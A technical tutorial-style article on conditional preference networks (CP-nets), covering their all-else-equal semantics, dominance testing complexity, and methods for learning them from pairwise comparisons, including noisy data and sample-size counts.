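# Learning conditional preference networks from choices and dilemmas

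## What a CP-net is and what it means to learn one

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact description of what someone prefers among alternatives that have several features. It consists of small tables, one per feature, that rank the feature's values. The ranking may depend on the values of other features. For example, a person may prefer red wine with meat but white wine with fish. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed CP-nets for product configurators, recommender systems and automated negotiation, where a program has to act on a person's preferences.

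Such tables might be written by the user or learned by a program from people's choices. In *CP-nets*, the article that set out the formalism and first appeared in 2004, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) had the user write them. For each feature, she names the other features that affect her preference, then ranks that feature's values for every combination of the others' values. *Learning tree-structured CP-nets with local search* reports that psychologists regard such direct elicitation as suspect. It also reports that learning a general CP-net from comparisons is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Comparing the two approaches first requires knowing what the tables commit a person to.

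### The parts of a network

A variable is a feature that can take one of several values, and an outcome is one complete alternative, with a value for every variable. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 outcomes, too many for a person to rank by hand. But people do say things like "I prefer red wine if there is meat". According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009), a CP-net takes this to mean that if two meals both contain meat and differ only in the wine, the one with red wine is better. The remark doesn't apply to two meals that also differ in the dessert. This is called the *ceteris paribus* reading, Latin for "all else equal".

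The parents of a variable are the other variables whose values affect the preference order of its own values. Each variable has a preference table with one row for each combination of its parents' values, and each row holds a strict order of the variable's own values. Arrows run from parents to children, so a CP-net is a directed graph with a table at every node. In an acyclic network, no variable depends on itself through a chain of parents. A separable network has no arrows. An acyclic network of ten two-valued variables with at most one parent each has at most 19 rows in total, though there are 1,024 possible outcomes.

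A dinner with two variables will serve as the running example.

| Variable | Parent's value | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | no parent | meat better than fish |
| Wine | meat | red better than white |
| Wine | fish | white better than red |

A swap is a pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one variable. The four possible meals contain four swaps, and the tables settle all of them. The row for meat puts meat-red above meat-white, and the row for fish puts fish-white above fish-red. The order of the main courses holds whatever the wine, so meat-red is above fish-red and meat-white is above fish-white. Three of these comparisons link up into a full order, from best to worst:

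meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red.

One outcome dominates another when a chain of worsening swaps leads from the first to the second. Here every meal dominates all those after it.

The middle link is odd because it ranks meat with the wrong wine above fish with the right wine, although the diner never weighed one fault against the other. Boutilier and colleagues obtain the same pattern with soup as the parent and wine as the child, and they call it somewhat surprising. It follows from the all-else-equal reading, because if meat is better than fish whatever the wine, it is better with white wine too. A fault in a parent therefore counts for more than a fault in its child. Reversing the arrow, so that red is always better than white and the main course has to suit the wine, changes the order to meat-red, fish-red, fish-white, meat-white. An algorithm that learns the arrow in the wrong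 direction therefore also gets the order of the meals wrong.

Let *X* be a variable, *u* a combination of values for its parents, and *y* a combination of values for all the other variables. A ranking of the outcomes satisfies the network if, for every *X*, *u* and *y*, the outcome (*x*, *u*, *y*) ranks above (*x′*, *u*, *y*) whenever the row for *u* puts *x* above *x′*. The network entails a comparison if the comparison holds in every ranking that satisfies the network. The network is consistent with a comparison if it does not entail the opposite. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic network has at least one ranking that satisfies it, and that an acyclic network entails a comparison exactly when a chain of swaps supports it.

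### Finding the best outcome and comparing two outcomes

A procedure called the forward sweep finds the best meal. It starts with a variable that has no parents, gives it its best value, and moves on to its children, using the row in each table that matches the values already set. Here it sets the main course to meat, then the wine to red, the best value in the row for meat. The sweep visits each variable once, and in an acyclic network it ends at the one outcome that dominates all the others.

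The sweep also works when some values are already fixed. The best meal is meat-white if only white wine is left, and fish-white if the guest insists on fish. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a medical record of six components, including a CT image, an X-ray and a physician's notes. A hand-written network determines how each component appears. When a reader zooms in on one part of the CT image, the sweep runs again with that value fixed. The X-ray then appears without segmentation, and the notes appear as a summary.

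For a configurator that completes a half-specified product, this is often all that is necessary. It is harder to compare two outcomes when neither is the best, such as the only two products in stock. The program must then search for a chain of swaps from one to the other, and the search can run into dead ends. For example, a search from meat-red to fish-white that changes the main course first arrives at fish-red, the worst meal, from which there is no further step down. Changing the wine first gives meat-white and then fish-white, which completes the chain. Four meals are easy to search, but thirty binary variables give over a billion outcomes, and the shortest chain may have to change the same variable many times. Boutilier and colleagues construct networks in which no variable has more than one parent and the shortest chain still grows with the square of the number of variables.

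The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the graph. For two-valued variables, the same article gives a dominance test that takes quadratic time if the graph is a tree. Testing dominance still takes only polynomial time if the graph has no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored, provided the number of parents stays below some constant. If the graph may contain such loops, the problem is NP-complete even when at most one directed path joins any two variables. It is at least as hard for acyclic networks in general, and Boutilier and colleagues left open whether it is harder. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, add that the quadratic test for trees can miss chains when variables have more than two values. For networks with cycles, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, prove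 that deciding dominance is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

It is no easier to establish that neither of two outcomes dominates the other. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete for some classes of acyclic networks. A chain is a short proof that a network ranks a pair, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that no chain exists.

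These are worst cases, and typical ones may be easier. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, devised a way to draw CP-nets uniformly at random and measured the shortest chains in them. They conjecture that, with two-valued variables and complete tables, the average length of these chains grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The conjecture concerns random networks, and people's networks may differ considerably from those.

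Checking whether one outcome *may* rank above another takes less computation than checking whether it *must*. In an acyclic network, one pass over the variables always finds at least one allowed order for a pair of outcomes. Sorting *m* outcomes over *n* variables into an order that fits the network takes time proportional to *nm*². Such an order is enough for a shop that only wants to list its stock sensibly.

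### What CP-nets cannot express

Now suppose that the diner likes her wine and main course to match. As before, she prefers red wine if the main course is meat and white if it is fish. But she also prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. Goldsmith and colleagues use this diner to argue that acyclic networks are too weak even for some simple choices. Her preferences are coherent, but no acyclic network yields them. Wine has to be a parent of the main course because her preference between main courses depends on the wine, and the main course has to be a parent of wine because her preference between wines depends on the main course.

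A network with a cycle can represent her, but some networks with cycles are inconsistent. For example, a diner might want red wine with meat and white with fish, but also fish with red and meat with white. She would move from meat-white to meat-red, then to fish-red, then to fish-white and back to meat-white, and every step would be an improvement.

With two variables, the ban on cycles rules out eight of the 24 strict rankings of the four meals. These eight put meat-red and fish-white in the top two places or the bottom two. The other 16 each fit some acyclic network. The share ruled out grows quickly with more variables. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a result by Xia, Conitzer and Lang that, for two-valued variables, exponentially fewer rankings fit an acyclic network than exist in total.

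Boutilier and colleagues were less worried about cycles because they had found it difficult to think of natural cyclic networks in most domains. A cycle makes all the variables in it equally important, and usually one of them matters more. One can also merge the variables in a cycle into a single variable ("meal", with four values), though this makes the tables larger. This defence is fair when a designer writes the network and can spot the cycle. It helps less when an algorithm has to fit whatever preferences people have, since nobody tells the algorithm which variables to merge.

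CP-nets also leave most trade-offs unranked. Suppose the original dinner also includes a dessert, and cake is better than fruit whatever the rest of the meal. Meat with white wine and cake can't be ranked against meat with red wine and fruit, because no chain leads from either to the other. Of the 28 pairs among the eight possible meals, six are unranked, and in each of them the better dinner comes with the worse dessert. The share of unranked pairs rises sharply with more independent variables, reaching about 89 per cent in a separable network of ten two-valued variables. A lexicographic model, in which the highest-ranked feature on which two outcomes differ decides between them, would rank every pair, but it would assign the diner priorities that she may not have.

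Whether it matters that a CP-net leaves some pairs unranked depends on the use. Gimenez and Mengin, in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that any complete ranking gives rise to a CP-net and that, if this network is acyclic, it gives the same best completion as the ranking for every partly specified alternative. A configurator needs only these best completions, so it loses nothing from the unranked pairs, but a program that must choose between two imperfect options may find that the network doesn't rank them.

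A tie in one table can leave a CP-net with no ranking that satisfies it. For example, a diner may be indifferent between meat and fish but prefer red wine with meat and white with fish. If the main-course table has a tie and the wine table stays the same, meat-red must be better than meat-white, meat-white as good as fish-white, fish-white better than fish-red, and fish-red as good as meat-red. No ranking can satisfy all four, because meat-red would have to be better than itself.

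### What there is to learn

Learning a CP-net can mean finding the tables, the dependencies or the variables themselves, and these differ a great deal in difficulty.

Once the rest of the network is known, a few answers are enough to fill in the tables. If the learner (the program that fits the network) already has the arrow from main course to wine, it can complete the dinner network with three truthful answers, one for each table row.

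Finding the dependencies is harder. Suppose the diner has said that they prefer meat to fish with either wine, and red wine to white with meat. The dinner network fits these answers, but so does a separable network in which red is always better. To distinguish the two, the learner has to ask which wine the diner prefers with fish. With ten variables, each variable has 512 possible sets of parents, and the learner has to choose one set for each without creating a cycle.

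Choosing the variables is the hardest part, and nearly all the work on learning CP-nets takes them as given. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, learn the graph and the tables over a fixed list of variables. Gimenez and Mengin take the list as input, along with a record of past sales. A bad list can make learning fail. If the diner's taste in wine depends on the season, and no variable records the season, she will seem to contradict herself from one month to the next, and no network over main course and wine will fit her choices.

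The choice of values matters too. Yaman and desJardins describe an online auctioneer whose preferred form of payment depends on a price between 1 and 1,000 dollars. An ordinary table needs 1,000 rows, although the order changes only once, at 50 dollars. Grouping the prices into "low" and "high" would shrink the table but erase the preference for a lower price within each group. Someone has to choose the values before learning starts, so even a learned CP-net is partly specified by hand.

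In 2017 Allen and colleagues described real-world data for CP-nets as nonexistent. Researchers mostly tested their methods on artificial networks, often without explaining how they had generated them. Businesses don't usually store comparisons between pairs of outcomes, but they do store sales records, and Gimenez and Mengin use those of a car maker.

How much data would be enough? Three terms from learning theory recur in the answers.

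Sample complexity is the number of examples sufficient to learn a model to a stated accuracy with a stated probability. An example may be a comparison between two outcomes or a recorded purchase. The number depends on how many candidate networks the learner has to distinguish, so it is smaller if the network is assumed to be separable than if any acyclic graph is possible. Sample complexity does not measure computing time. Finding the network that best fits the examples can be NP-hard even when a modest number of them is sufficient.

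Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, is a standard setting for such counts. The training examples and later cases come at random from the same fixed source. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a model whose error is at most ε. If error means the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong, then ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 allow one mistake in twenty, and a worse result than that for one training set in a hundred. This standard gives little protection against errors in rare cases, so if fish turns up in one comparison in a thousand, a network with the wrong wine for fish can still pass.

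The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a class of models is. A class "shatters" a set of comparisons if it contains a model for every possible pattern of answers to them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The four swaps of the dinner allow 16 patterns of answers. Acyclic networks produce 12 of these, and the other four would need each variable to depend on the other, so the class does not shatter all four swaps. It does shatter any three, because whatever the first three answers are, some answer to the fourth keeps the network acyclic. The VC dimension of acyclic networks over these two variables, with swaps as examples, is therefore 3. Alanazi and colleagues explain that, both in PAC learning and in learning by querying a user, known bounds on the necessary number of examples or questions grow in proportion to the VC dimension.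 These bounds show how far a given algorithm is from the best possible one.

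## Fitting a network to pairwise comparisons

The most basic data for a learner are pairwise comparisons, which record that a person preferred one outcome to another. They might come from a questionnaire, or from a deli that notes which of two sandwiches a customer took. Chevaleyre, Koriche and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Ordinal Preferences on Multiattribute Domains*, call learning passive when the comparisons already exist and the learner only looks for a network that fits them. In active learning, which Koriche and Zanuttini (2009) studied in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries*, the learner chooses the questions.

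### What a single comparison establishes

Suppose the diner prefers meat-red to meat-white. These two meals are a swap, since they differ only in the wine. Any network with complete tables ranks the two meals of a swap one way or the other, so the learner has to put red above white in the row of the wine table that applies to meat. If the main course is a parent of wine, this fills the row for meat and leaves the row for fish open. If wine has no parents, the same answer fills the whole table. A swap fixes one row of one table, but the learner has to identify the parents to determine how much that row covers.

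A pair that differs in several variables is harder to use. Suppose the diner prefers meat-white to fish-red, and the learner considers only separable networks. There are four such networks over main course and wine.

| Main course | Wine | Effect on "meat-white over fish-red" |
|---|---|---|
| meat better | white better | entails it |
| meat better | red better | leaves it open |
| fish better | white better | leaves it open |
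| fish better | red better | entails the opposite |

One network entails the comparison and three are consistent with it. In the two middle rows, each meal has one preferred and one non-preferred value, and a separable network cannot weigh them against each other.

The difference between requiring entailment and requiring only consistency grows with the number of variables in which two outcomes differ. If they differ in *d* two-valued variables, a separable network can order the values of those variables in 2^*d* ways. Exactly one of these entails the comparison, and exactly one entails the opposite. For a swap, where *d* is 1, these are the only two orderings, so the requirements are equivalent. For a pair that differs in ten variables, a learner that requires entailment can fill ten tables from one answer, while one that requires only consistency rules out one of 1,024 possibilities.

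### Whether the network must entail the answers

In the earliest work on learning CP-nets, Athienitou and Dimopoulos (2007) looked for a network that entails every comparison. Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, distinguished this from two looser notions of fit and argued that entailment can be too strict. In one of their examples, a person would rather be rich than poor whatever the weather tomorrow, and would rather have sun than rain whether rich or poor. Forced to choose, she would take riches and rain over poverty and sun, but her other two preferences do not entail this choice.

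These preferences are ordinary and rank all four outcomes, but no CP-net entails the whole ranking. To entail the last preference, a network would need a chain of worsening swaps from rich-rain to poor-sun. Any chain between them must pass through rich-sun, which is better than rich-rain, or poor-rain, which is worse than poor-sun, so at least one swap would be an improvement.

A learner that requires entailment therefore fails if it is given all her answers. The result is worse if it is given only her preference for rich-rain over poor-sun. The only separable network that entails this answer ranks rain above sun, so the learner infers that she likes rain, when she said only that money matters more to her than the weather.

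Such answers would be common, because a separable network leaves most pairs unranked. If a person's tastes exactly fit such a network over ten two-valued variables, and she answers five comparisons drawn at random, the chance that her network entails all five answers is about one in 60,000.

Lang and Mengin conclude that a CP-net should count as a partial description of someone's preferences. If it leaves a pair unranked, the person may still have a preference between the two that the tables can't express. On this understanding, a network only needs to be consistent with her answers.

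A network can be consistent with each of several answers but not with all of them together. Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish, red wine to white and cake to fruit, all else being equal. She says she would take fish, white wine and cake over meat, red wine and fruit, which is possible if dessert matters more to her than the rest of the meal. She also says she would take meat, white wine and fruit over fish, red wine and cake, which is possible if the main course matters more than the rest. Given her tastes, the two answers can't both hold, because they create a cycle: fish-white-cake is better than meat-red-fruit, which is better than meat-white-fruit, which is better than fish-red-cake, which is better than fish-white-cake.

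Lang and Mengin call a network weakly compatible with a set of comparisons if it is consistent with each one separately, and strongly compatible if a single ranking can satisfy the network and agree with all the comparisons. The strong standard seems natural for one person's considered answers, while the weak standard makes more sense for a group. In another of their examples, everyone would like a fine dinner and everyone would like a 50-dollar award, but some would choose the dinner over the money and others the reverse. No single ranking agrees with all their choices, but one separable network describes the preferences they share.

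### Why the looser standard takes more computation

More networks meet the looser standard, so one might expect it to be easier to find one. For separable networks the opposite is true.

A separable network over two-valued variables entails a comparison only if every variable on which the outcomes differ takes its better value in the preferred outcome. Each comparison therefore fixes the order of values for each of those variables. For example, a network that entails "meat-white over fish-red" must rank meat above fish *and* white above red. The learner collects these orders from the comparisons. If two of them conflict, no separable network entails all the comparisons. Otherwise, these orders define the network, and the values of any remaining variable can be ordered either way. This takes polynomial time.

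Weak compatibility replaces "and" with "or". If someone prefers fish-red-cake to meat-white-fruit, then fish is better than meat, or red is better than white, or cake is better than fruit. The learner can't settle on any of the three orders yet, because either of the other two might be the true reason. It has to find one set of orders that makes every such statement true. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every "or" statement in a list true.

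Lang and Mengin show that the translation also works in the other direction. 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every statement has three parts, is also NP-complete. For any list of such statements, they create a two-valued variable for each proposition and a comparison for each statement. The two outcomes in each comparison differ in exactly the three variables that the statement mentions. A separable network is weakly compatible with these comparisons exactly when the list is satisfiable, so a fast method for fitting separable networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Since it is also easy to check whether a proposed network fits, the fitting problem is NP-complete.

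Finding a strongly compatible network is NP-complete too. To check a proposed network, one draws a graph of the outcomes in the comparisons, with an arrow for each preference from the network or the data, and looks for a cycle. With *m* comparisons there are at most 2*m* outcomes, so the check is quick. To prove hardness, Lang and Mengin start with a weak-compatibility problem and add a marker variable for each comparison, which takes one value in that comparison and the other value in the rest. The comparisons then concern different situations and can't form a cycle with each other, so solving the strong problem also solves the weak one.

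These are worst-case results, and programs for SAT often do well on the cases that arise in practice. Lang and Mengin propose using these programs directly for weak compatibility. For strong compatibility, they suggest generating weakly compatible networks and testing each for circles. The weak problem becomes easy when the variables are two-valued and the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two of them, because every statement then has at most two parts.

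When there are many comparisons and few variables, probably no separable network fits them all. The learner can then look for a network consistent with as many comparisons as possible. This amounts to MAXSAT, the problem of making as many "or" statements true as possible. The learning problem remains NP-hard even when the compared outcomes differ in at most two variables, though approximate methods exist.

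Arrows make the translation much longer. Suppose the main course is a parent of wine and the diner prefers fish-red to meat-white. A network consistent with her answer cannot contain a worsening chain from meat-white to fish-red. One chain changes the main course first, and it exists if meat is better than fish and white is better than red with fish. The other changes the wine first, and it exists if white is better than red with meat and meat is better than fish. The learner needs a separate statement to block each chain. Ten differing variables can each be changed once in 3,628,800 different orders. Lang and Mengin point out that the number of statements can grow exponentially even if every variable has only a few parents.

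Tree-shaped networks, in which each variable has at most one parent, lie between the two cases. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, in *Learning tree-structured CP-nets with local search* (2017), state that one can decide in polynomial time whether some tree over two-valued variables entails a set of comparisons. They also infer that it is hard to find a tree that need only be weakly or strongly compatible with the comparisons, since separable networks are trees and are already hard to find. The conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from that fact alone. A tree may fit the comparisons when no separable network does, so the wider class can be easier to search.

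### Filling the tables by 2-SAT

Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, again aimed for entailment and developed a method for networks with arrows. They proved that learning a CP-net from comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions, so their method needs a further assumption about the comparisons, which they call transparent entailment.

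Entailment in general depends on chains. Partway through a chain, some of a variable's parents may have changed and others not, so the chain may use a row of the variable's table that matches neither of the two outcomes. Transparent entailment depends only on the row that matches the parents' values in the better outcome and the row that matches their values in the worse one. For each variable on which the outcomes differ, at least one of these rows must favour the value in the better outcome.

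If this holds for every differing variable, a worsening chain exists, and one can build it by going through the variables from parents to children. When the row for the better outcome favours that outcome's value of the variable, the change goes at the front of the sequence, before any parent has changed. Otherwise it goes at the end, after all the parents have changed. In both cases the change makes the outcome worse, as the chain requires.

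In the dinner network, "meat-white over fish-red" passes this test. The main-course table ranks meat above fish. The row for fish favours white wine but the row for meat does not, so the main course must change before the wine. The chain is meat-white, fish-white, fish-red.

With this restriction, each statement about a table has at most two parts. If the main course is the parent of wine, "meat-white over fish-red" requires that white be better with meat or that white be better with fish. In a swap, both outcomes match the same row, so the statement has only one part. SAT with at most two parts per statement is called 2-SAT and, unlike 3-SAT, is known to be solvable quickly. When one part of a statement is false, the other must be true, so the learner can follow the consequences from row to row without trying combinations.

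The method builds the network from the top down, in these steps:

1. Start with no variables in the network and a fixed limit on the number of parents.
2. Take a variable that is not yet in the network and a possible set of parents from among those that are, beginning with none at all.
3. Write down the two-part statements that the comparisons imply for its table, and solve them as a 2-SAT problem.
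4. If there is a solution, add the variable with these parents and this table. If there is none, try another set of parents or another variable.
5. Stop when every variable is in the network, or report failure when none of the remaining ones can be added.

The resulting network can't contain a cycle, because the learner always adds parents before their children. The learner never has to remove a variable, since each addition only gives the remaining variables more possible parents. With ten variables and at most two parents each, a variable has at most 46 possible sets of parents. For any fixed limit on the number of parents, the running time is polynomial.

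Suppose the diner answers that meat-white is better than fish-red and that meat-red is better than meat-white. The first answer puts meat above fish, and the main course enters the network without parents. If wine also has no parents, the first answer requires white to be better than red and the second requires the reverse, so there is no solution. If the main course is the parent of wine, the second answer puts red above white in the row for meat, and the first answer can then hold only if white is better with fish. The learner therefore adds an arrow from the main course to wine and fills the row for fish without any comparison between two meals with fish.

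That inference is correct if the diner's preferences match the dinner network. But the same two answers also fit a diner who always prefers red and cares more about the main course than about the wine. For her, the learner infers a dependency that doesn't exist and will wrongly recommend white wine with fish. If she then says that she prefers fish-red to fish-white, no table fits and the method reports failure. The person in the riches and rain example posed the same problem, which recurs here because the method still looks for a network that entails the answers.

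The method is a PAC (probably approximately correct) learner, provided that some network within the limits transparently entails all the comparisons. A network that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of comparisons has less than a 0.6 per cent chance of fitting 100 random ones. But with many possible networks, a bad one might still fit by chance. Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi, in a 2016 tutorial on CP-nets, count 12 acyclic networks over two two-valued variables, 488 over three and 481,776 over four. The learner needs enough comparisons to make it unlikely that any bad network fits them all.

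The method may fail to find a network that entails all the comparisons even when one exists. Suppose meat is better than fish, soup is better than salad, and the preferred wine depends on both choices. Red is better with soup and fish, but white is better with soup and meat, and also with salad and fish. The network entails that a meal of soup, meat and red wine is better than one of salad, fish and white wine. The chain from the first meal to the second changes meat to fish, then red wine to white, then soup to salad. The change of wine uses the row for soup and fish, which matches neither meal, so the entailment is not transparent.

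Allen, Siler and Goldsmith report a proof, omitted for brevity, that this problem does not arise for two-valued trees, so the method succeeds if any such tree entails the comparisons. The method also requires two-valued variables. An extension that Allen published in 2013 allows more values and indifference, but according to the 2016 tutorial, filling the tables then requires 3-SAT instead of 2-SAT, so this step is no longer guaranteed to be fast.

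### When the answers contradict each other

All the methods so far assume that the answers are correct, but real answers often aren't. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith mention people who click on the wrong item, who choose a meal that a guest will also enjoy, or who have stopped liking a dish since the data were collected. They cite a study by Kamishima and Akaho, who asked consumers to rank ten kinds of sushi and, a few minutes later, to rate the same ten. In 68 per cent of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking.

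A figure of 68 per cent can arise even when far fewer than 68 per cent of pairwise answers are unreliable. Ten items form 45 pairs, and a single reversed pair makes the two orders disagree. If reversals were independent of each other, reversing about one pair in forty would produce that figure. Even this rate is a serious problem for a learner that has to fit every comparison.

Suppose a diner always prefers red wine, and 30 recorded swaps agree. In a 31st, with fish and fruit, she picked white by mistake. A wine table without parents can't fit all 31 answers. If no other swap had both fish and fruit, the learner can fit them all by making the main course and the dessert parents of wine. The mistake then gets its own row, and the network has two arrows that don't reflect the diner's tastes. An exception in the data may be an error or a sign of a dependency, so a learner for noisy data needs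 a rule for telling them apart.

One modest change to the 2-SAT method is to stop requiring a perfect fit. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, present what they call the first empirical investigation of an algorithm for learning CP-nets. They suggest, according to Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, using a MAXSAT program to fill the tables so that the network transparently entails as many comparisons as possible. A stray answer then leaves one comparison unsatisfied instead of ruling out the correct table. The learner still needs a limit on how many errors to tolerate before it adds a parent, because a larger table never makes the fit worse.

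#### Testing for dependencies

In 2013, Liu, Yao and colleagues used statistical hypothesis tests to make that decision. According to the 2016 tutorial, they used the chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. In the dinner example, such a test would compare how often the diner chose red with meat and with fish. If she chose red in 30 of 40 swaps with meat and in 14 of 40 with fish, the statistic is about 12.9, far above 3.84, the usual threshold at the 5 per cent level, so the learner would add an arrow. If she chose red 30 times with meat and 27 times with fish, the statistic is about 0.5, and the learner would treat the difference as noise.

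This gives a principled way to distinguish errors from dependencies, but it needs repeated observations, and testing at a fixed threshold can add false arrows. Ten variables have 90 possible arrows between them. If no variable depended on another, 90 separate tests at the 5 per cent level would still be expected to add four or five arrows.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested their method on the sushi data, which come from people. In 2017, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith knew of no other work on passively learning general CP-nets from noisy data, but they criticized the method's memory use. It builds the whole preference graph, in which every outcome is a node and every swap is an arrow. This graph is exponentially larger than the CP-net. Ten two-valued variables give 5,120 swaps, and twenty give more than ten million.

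#### Discarding the least weight of evidence

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples*, also work with the preference graph, in which dominance and consistency are easier to test than in the tables. They learn the graph by solving a 0-1 program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is either 0 or 1. Each comparison has a weight, and the aim is to find a consistent graph that entails comparisons with the greatest possible total weight. They then convert the graph into an equivalent CP-net.

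Suppose, for example, that the weights are the numbers of times the diner gave each answer. She preferred meat-red to fish-red three times, fish-red to fish-white once, and fish-white to meat-red twice. These answers form a cycle, so no ranking satisfies them all. The best solution drops the one answer preferring fish-red to fish-white and keeps the other five. One network that entails those five has wine as the parent and the main course as the child. In it, white is always better than red, fish is better with white, and meat is better with red.

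Liu and colleagues solve the program with branch and bound, which settles the unknowns one at a time and abandons a partial solution once no completion of it could beat the best solution found so far. This can save a lot of work, but the number of unknowns still grows with the size of the preference graph. Unlike the basic 2-SAT method, their method handles variables with more than two values. They tested it on simulated and real data and compared it with existing methods.

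A learner that maximises the weight of *entailed* comparisons runs into the difficulty with riches and rain again. Her three answers contain no errors or contradictions, but no network can entail them all, so the learner has to discard at least one. It can't distinguish an answer that expresses a trade-off from a mistaken one.

#### Local search over trees

Allen, Siler and Goldsmith avoid the preference graph by searching among the networks themselves. Their program, WALK-CP-NET, considers only trees over two-valued variables, for which dominance is quick to test. It stores each network's arrows as a Prüfer code, a sequence of integers that represents a tree, and each variable's table as a single bit. One bit is enough because each table has only two possible forms. A variable without a parent has two possible orders, and a variable with a parent must reverse its order when the parent's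 value changes, so choosing the order for one parent value fixes the other.

Ten variables allow about 2.4 trillion such networks, but each can be written as a list of only 19 numbers. Two networks are neighbours if their lists differ in one number, so a network over ten variables has 100 neighbours. The program starts from a random network and scores it against the data. Each comparison counts as 1 if the network entails it, −1 if the network entails its opposite, and 0 if the network leaves the pair unranked. The score is the average of these values.

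At each step, the program moves to the highest-scoring neighbour with a probability of 70 per cent, and otherwise to a random neighbour. The random moves help it leave a network that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. When the search stalls, it starts again from a new random network. After ten starts, it returns the best network it has found.

The tests used only simulated data. For each trial, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith drew a random tree over 10, 15 or 20 variables and used it to generate 100 comparisons from randomly chosen pairs. If the tree ranked a pair, they reversed the answer with a probability equal to the noise level, which was 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. If the tree did not rank the pair, they kept it with the same probability and gave it an arbitrary answer; otherwise they dropped it. They ran ten trials for each combination of noise level and number of variables.

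The second rule may add more noise than the first. In a separable network of ten variables, where about 89 per cent of pairs are unranked, this rule would make about a quarter of the comparisons arbitrary at the lowest noise level and more than half at the highest. The share may differ for trees with arrows, but the data were probably less reliable than the noise levels indicate.

The learned networks entailed a modest share of the comparisons, on average at least 75 per cent of the share that the generating trees entailed. They were consistent with a much larger share, usually larger than the generating trees were. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a separable network over ten variables, chosen at random without any data, is already consistent with about 94 per cent of random comparisons, since it leaves most of them unranked. A network that agrees with noisy data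 better than the network that generated them has also partly fitted the noise. The learned networks were scored on the same 100 comparisons the program learned from, so the scores don't show how well it would predict new ones.

#### Learning from a stream

The methods above need all the comparisons at the start. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that updates an acyclic network as comparisons arrive, even when some are wrong. The algorithm uses measures from information theory to estimate which variables affect a preference, and the Hoeffding bound to determine when the evidence is strong enough to change the network.

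An information measure quantifies how much one variable helps to predict a preference for the values of another. If the diner chooses red half the time overall, her choice of wine has one bit of uncertainty. If she eats meat and fish equally often, and chooses red nine times in ten with meat and once in ten with fish, knowing the main course reduces this uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. Knowing the dessert might reduce it only to 0.95 bits. The main course is then the better candidate for a parent, provided the difference isn't due to chance in the first few dinners.

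The Hoeffding bound limits how far an average over independent observations is likely to lie from its true value. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the average of 100 observations exceeds the true value by more than about 0.15 at most one time in a hundred. After 1,000 observations, the margin shrinks to about 0.05. A learner can wait to add the arrow until the best candidate's lead exceeds the margin. This prevents an occasional mistake from changing the network but still allows the learner to add a real dependency eventually, without storing every comparison.

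Labernia and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to learn CP-nets online in the presence of noise. They support it with a theoretical analysis and experiments on synthetic and real data. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) extends the work to contradictions between several users, again with tests on synthetic and real databases. These contradictions need not be mistakes, since two guests can disagree about a hotel and both report their own tastes correctly.

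#### How to tell whether a learned network is right

These methods are difficult to compare by their results because they optimise different things and there are several ways to measure error. Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi list some of these measures, including whether the learner recovered the true network exactly, how many pairs of outcomes the learned network ranks differently from the true one, and how many changes to its arrows and tables would correct it.

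Suppose the dinner network is the true one and a learner returns the separable network in which meat and red are always better. Adding one arrow and changing the wine table to match would correct it. Of the six pairs of meals, the learned network ranks four correctly, does not rank meat-white against fish-red, and ranks the two fish meals in the wrong order. Depending on the measure, this counts as one error, two errors or complete failure. For a shop that only needs to recommend the best dinner, the learned network is wrong only when meat has run out.

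All these measures are available for simulated data, because the experimenter knows the network that produced the answers. When the data come from people, nobody knows the true arrows, so one can only check whether the learned network predicts further answers. That check requires comparisons that people have actually made, which are hard to collect. Laing (2020) points out in *Conditional Preference Networks* that researchers often cannot observe pairwise preferences passively, particularly online, where users typically choose from many options at once.

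## How many comparisons or questions are needed

Getting pairwise comparisons usually means asking people for them, and few people will answer hundreds of questions. The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the tables, whether the network's arrows are given in advance, and who picks the questions.

### Counting rows and swaps

An acyclic network of *n* two-valued variables, each with at most *k* parents, has the most table rows when the variables can be ordered so that each has as many parents as the limit allows from those before it. The first *k* tables then have 1, 2, 4 rows and so on, and the other *n* − *k* tables have 2^*k* rows each. Alanazi and colleagues add these up to (*n* − *k*)·2^*k* + 2^*k* − 1 rows. With seven variables, that is 7 rows if the network is separable, 13 with at most one parent per variable, 23 with at most two, and 127 with no limit, since the last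 variable can then have six parents.

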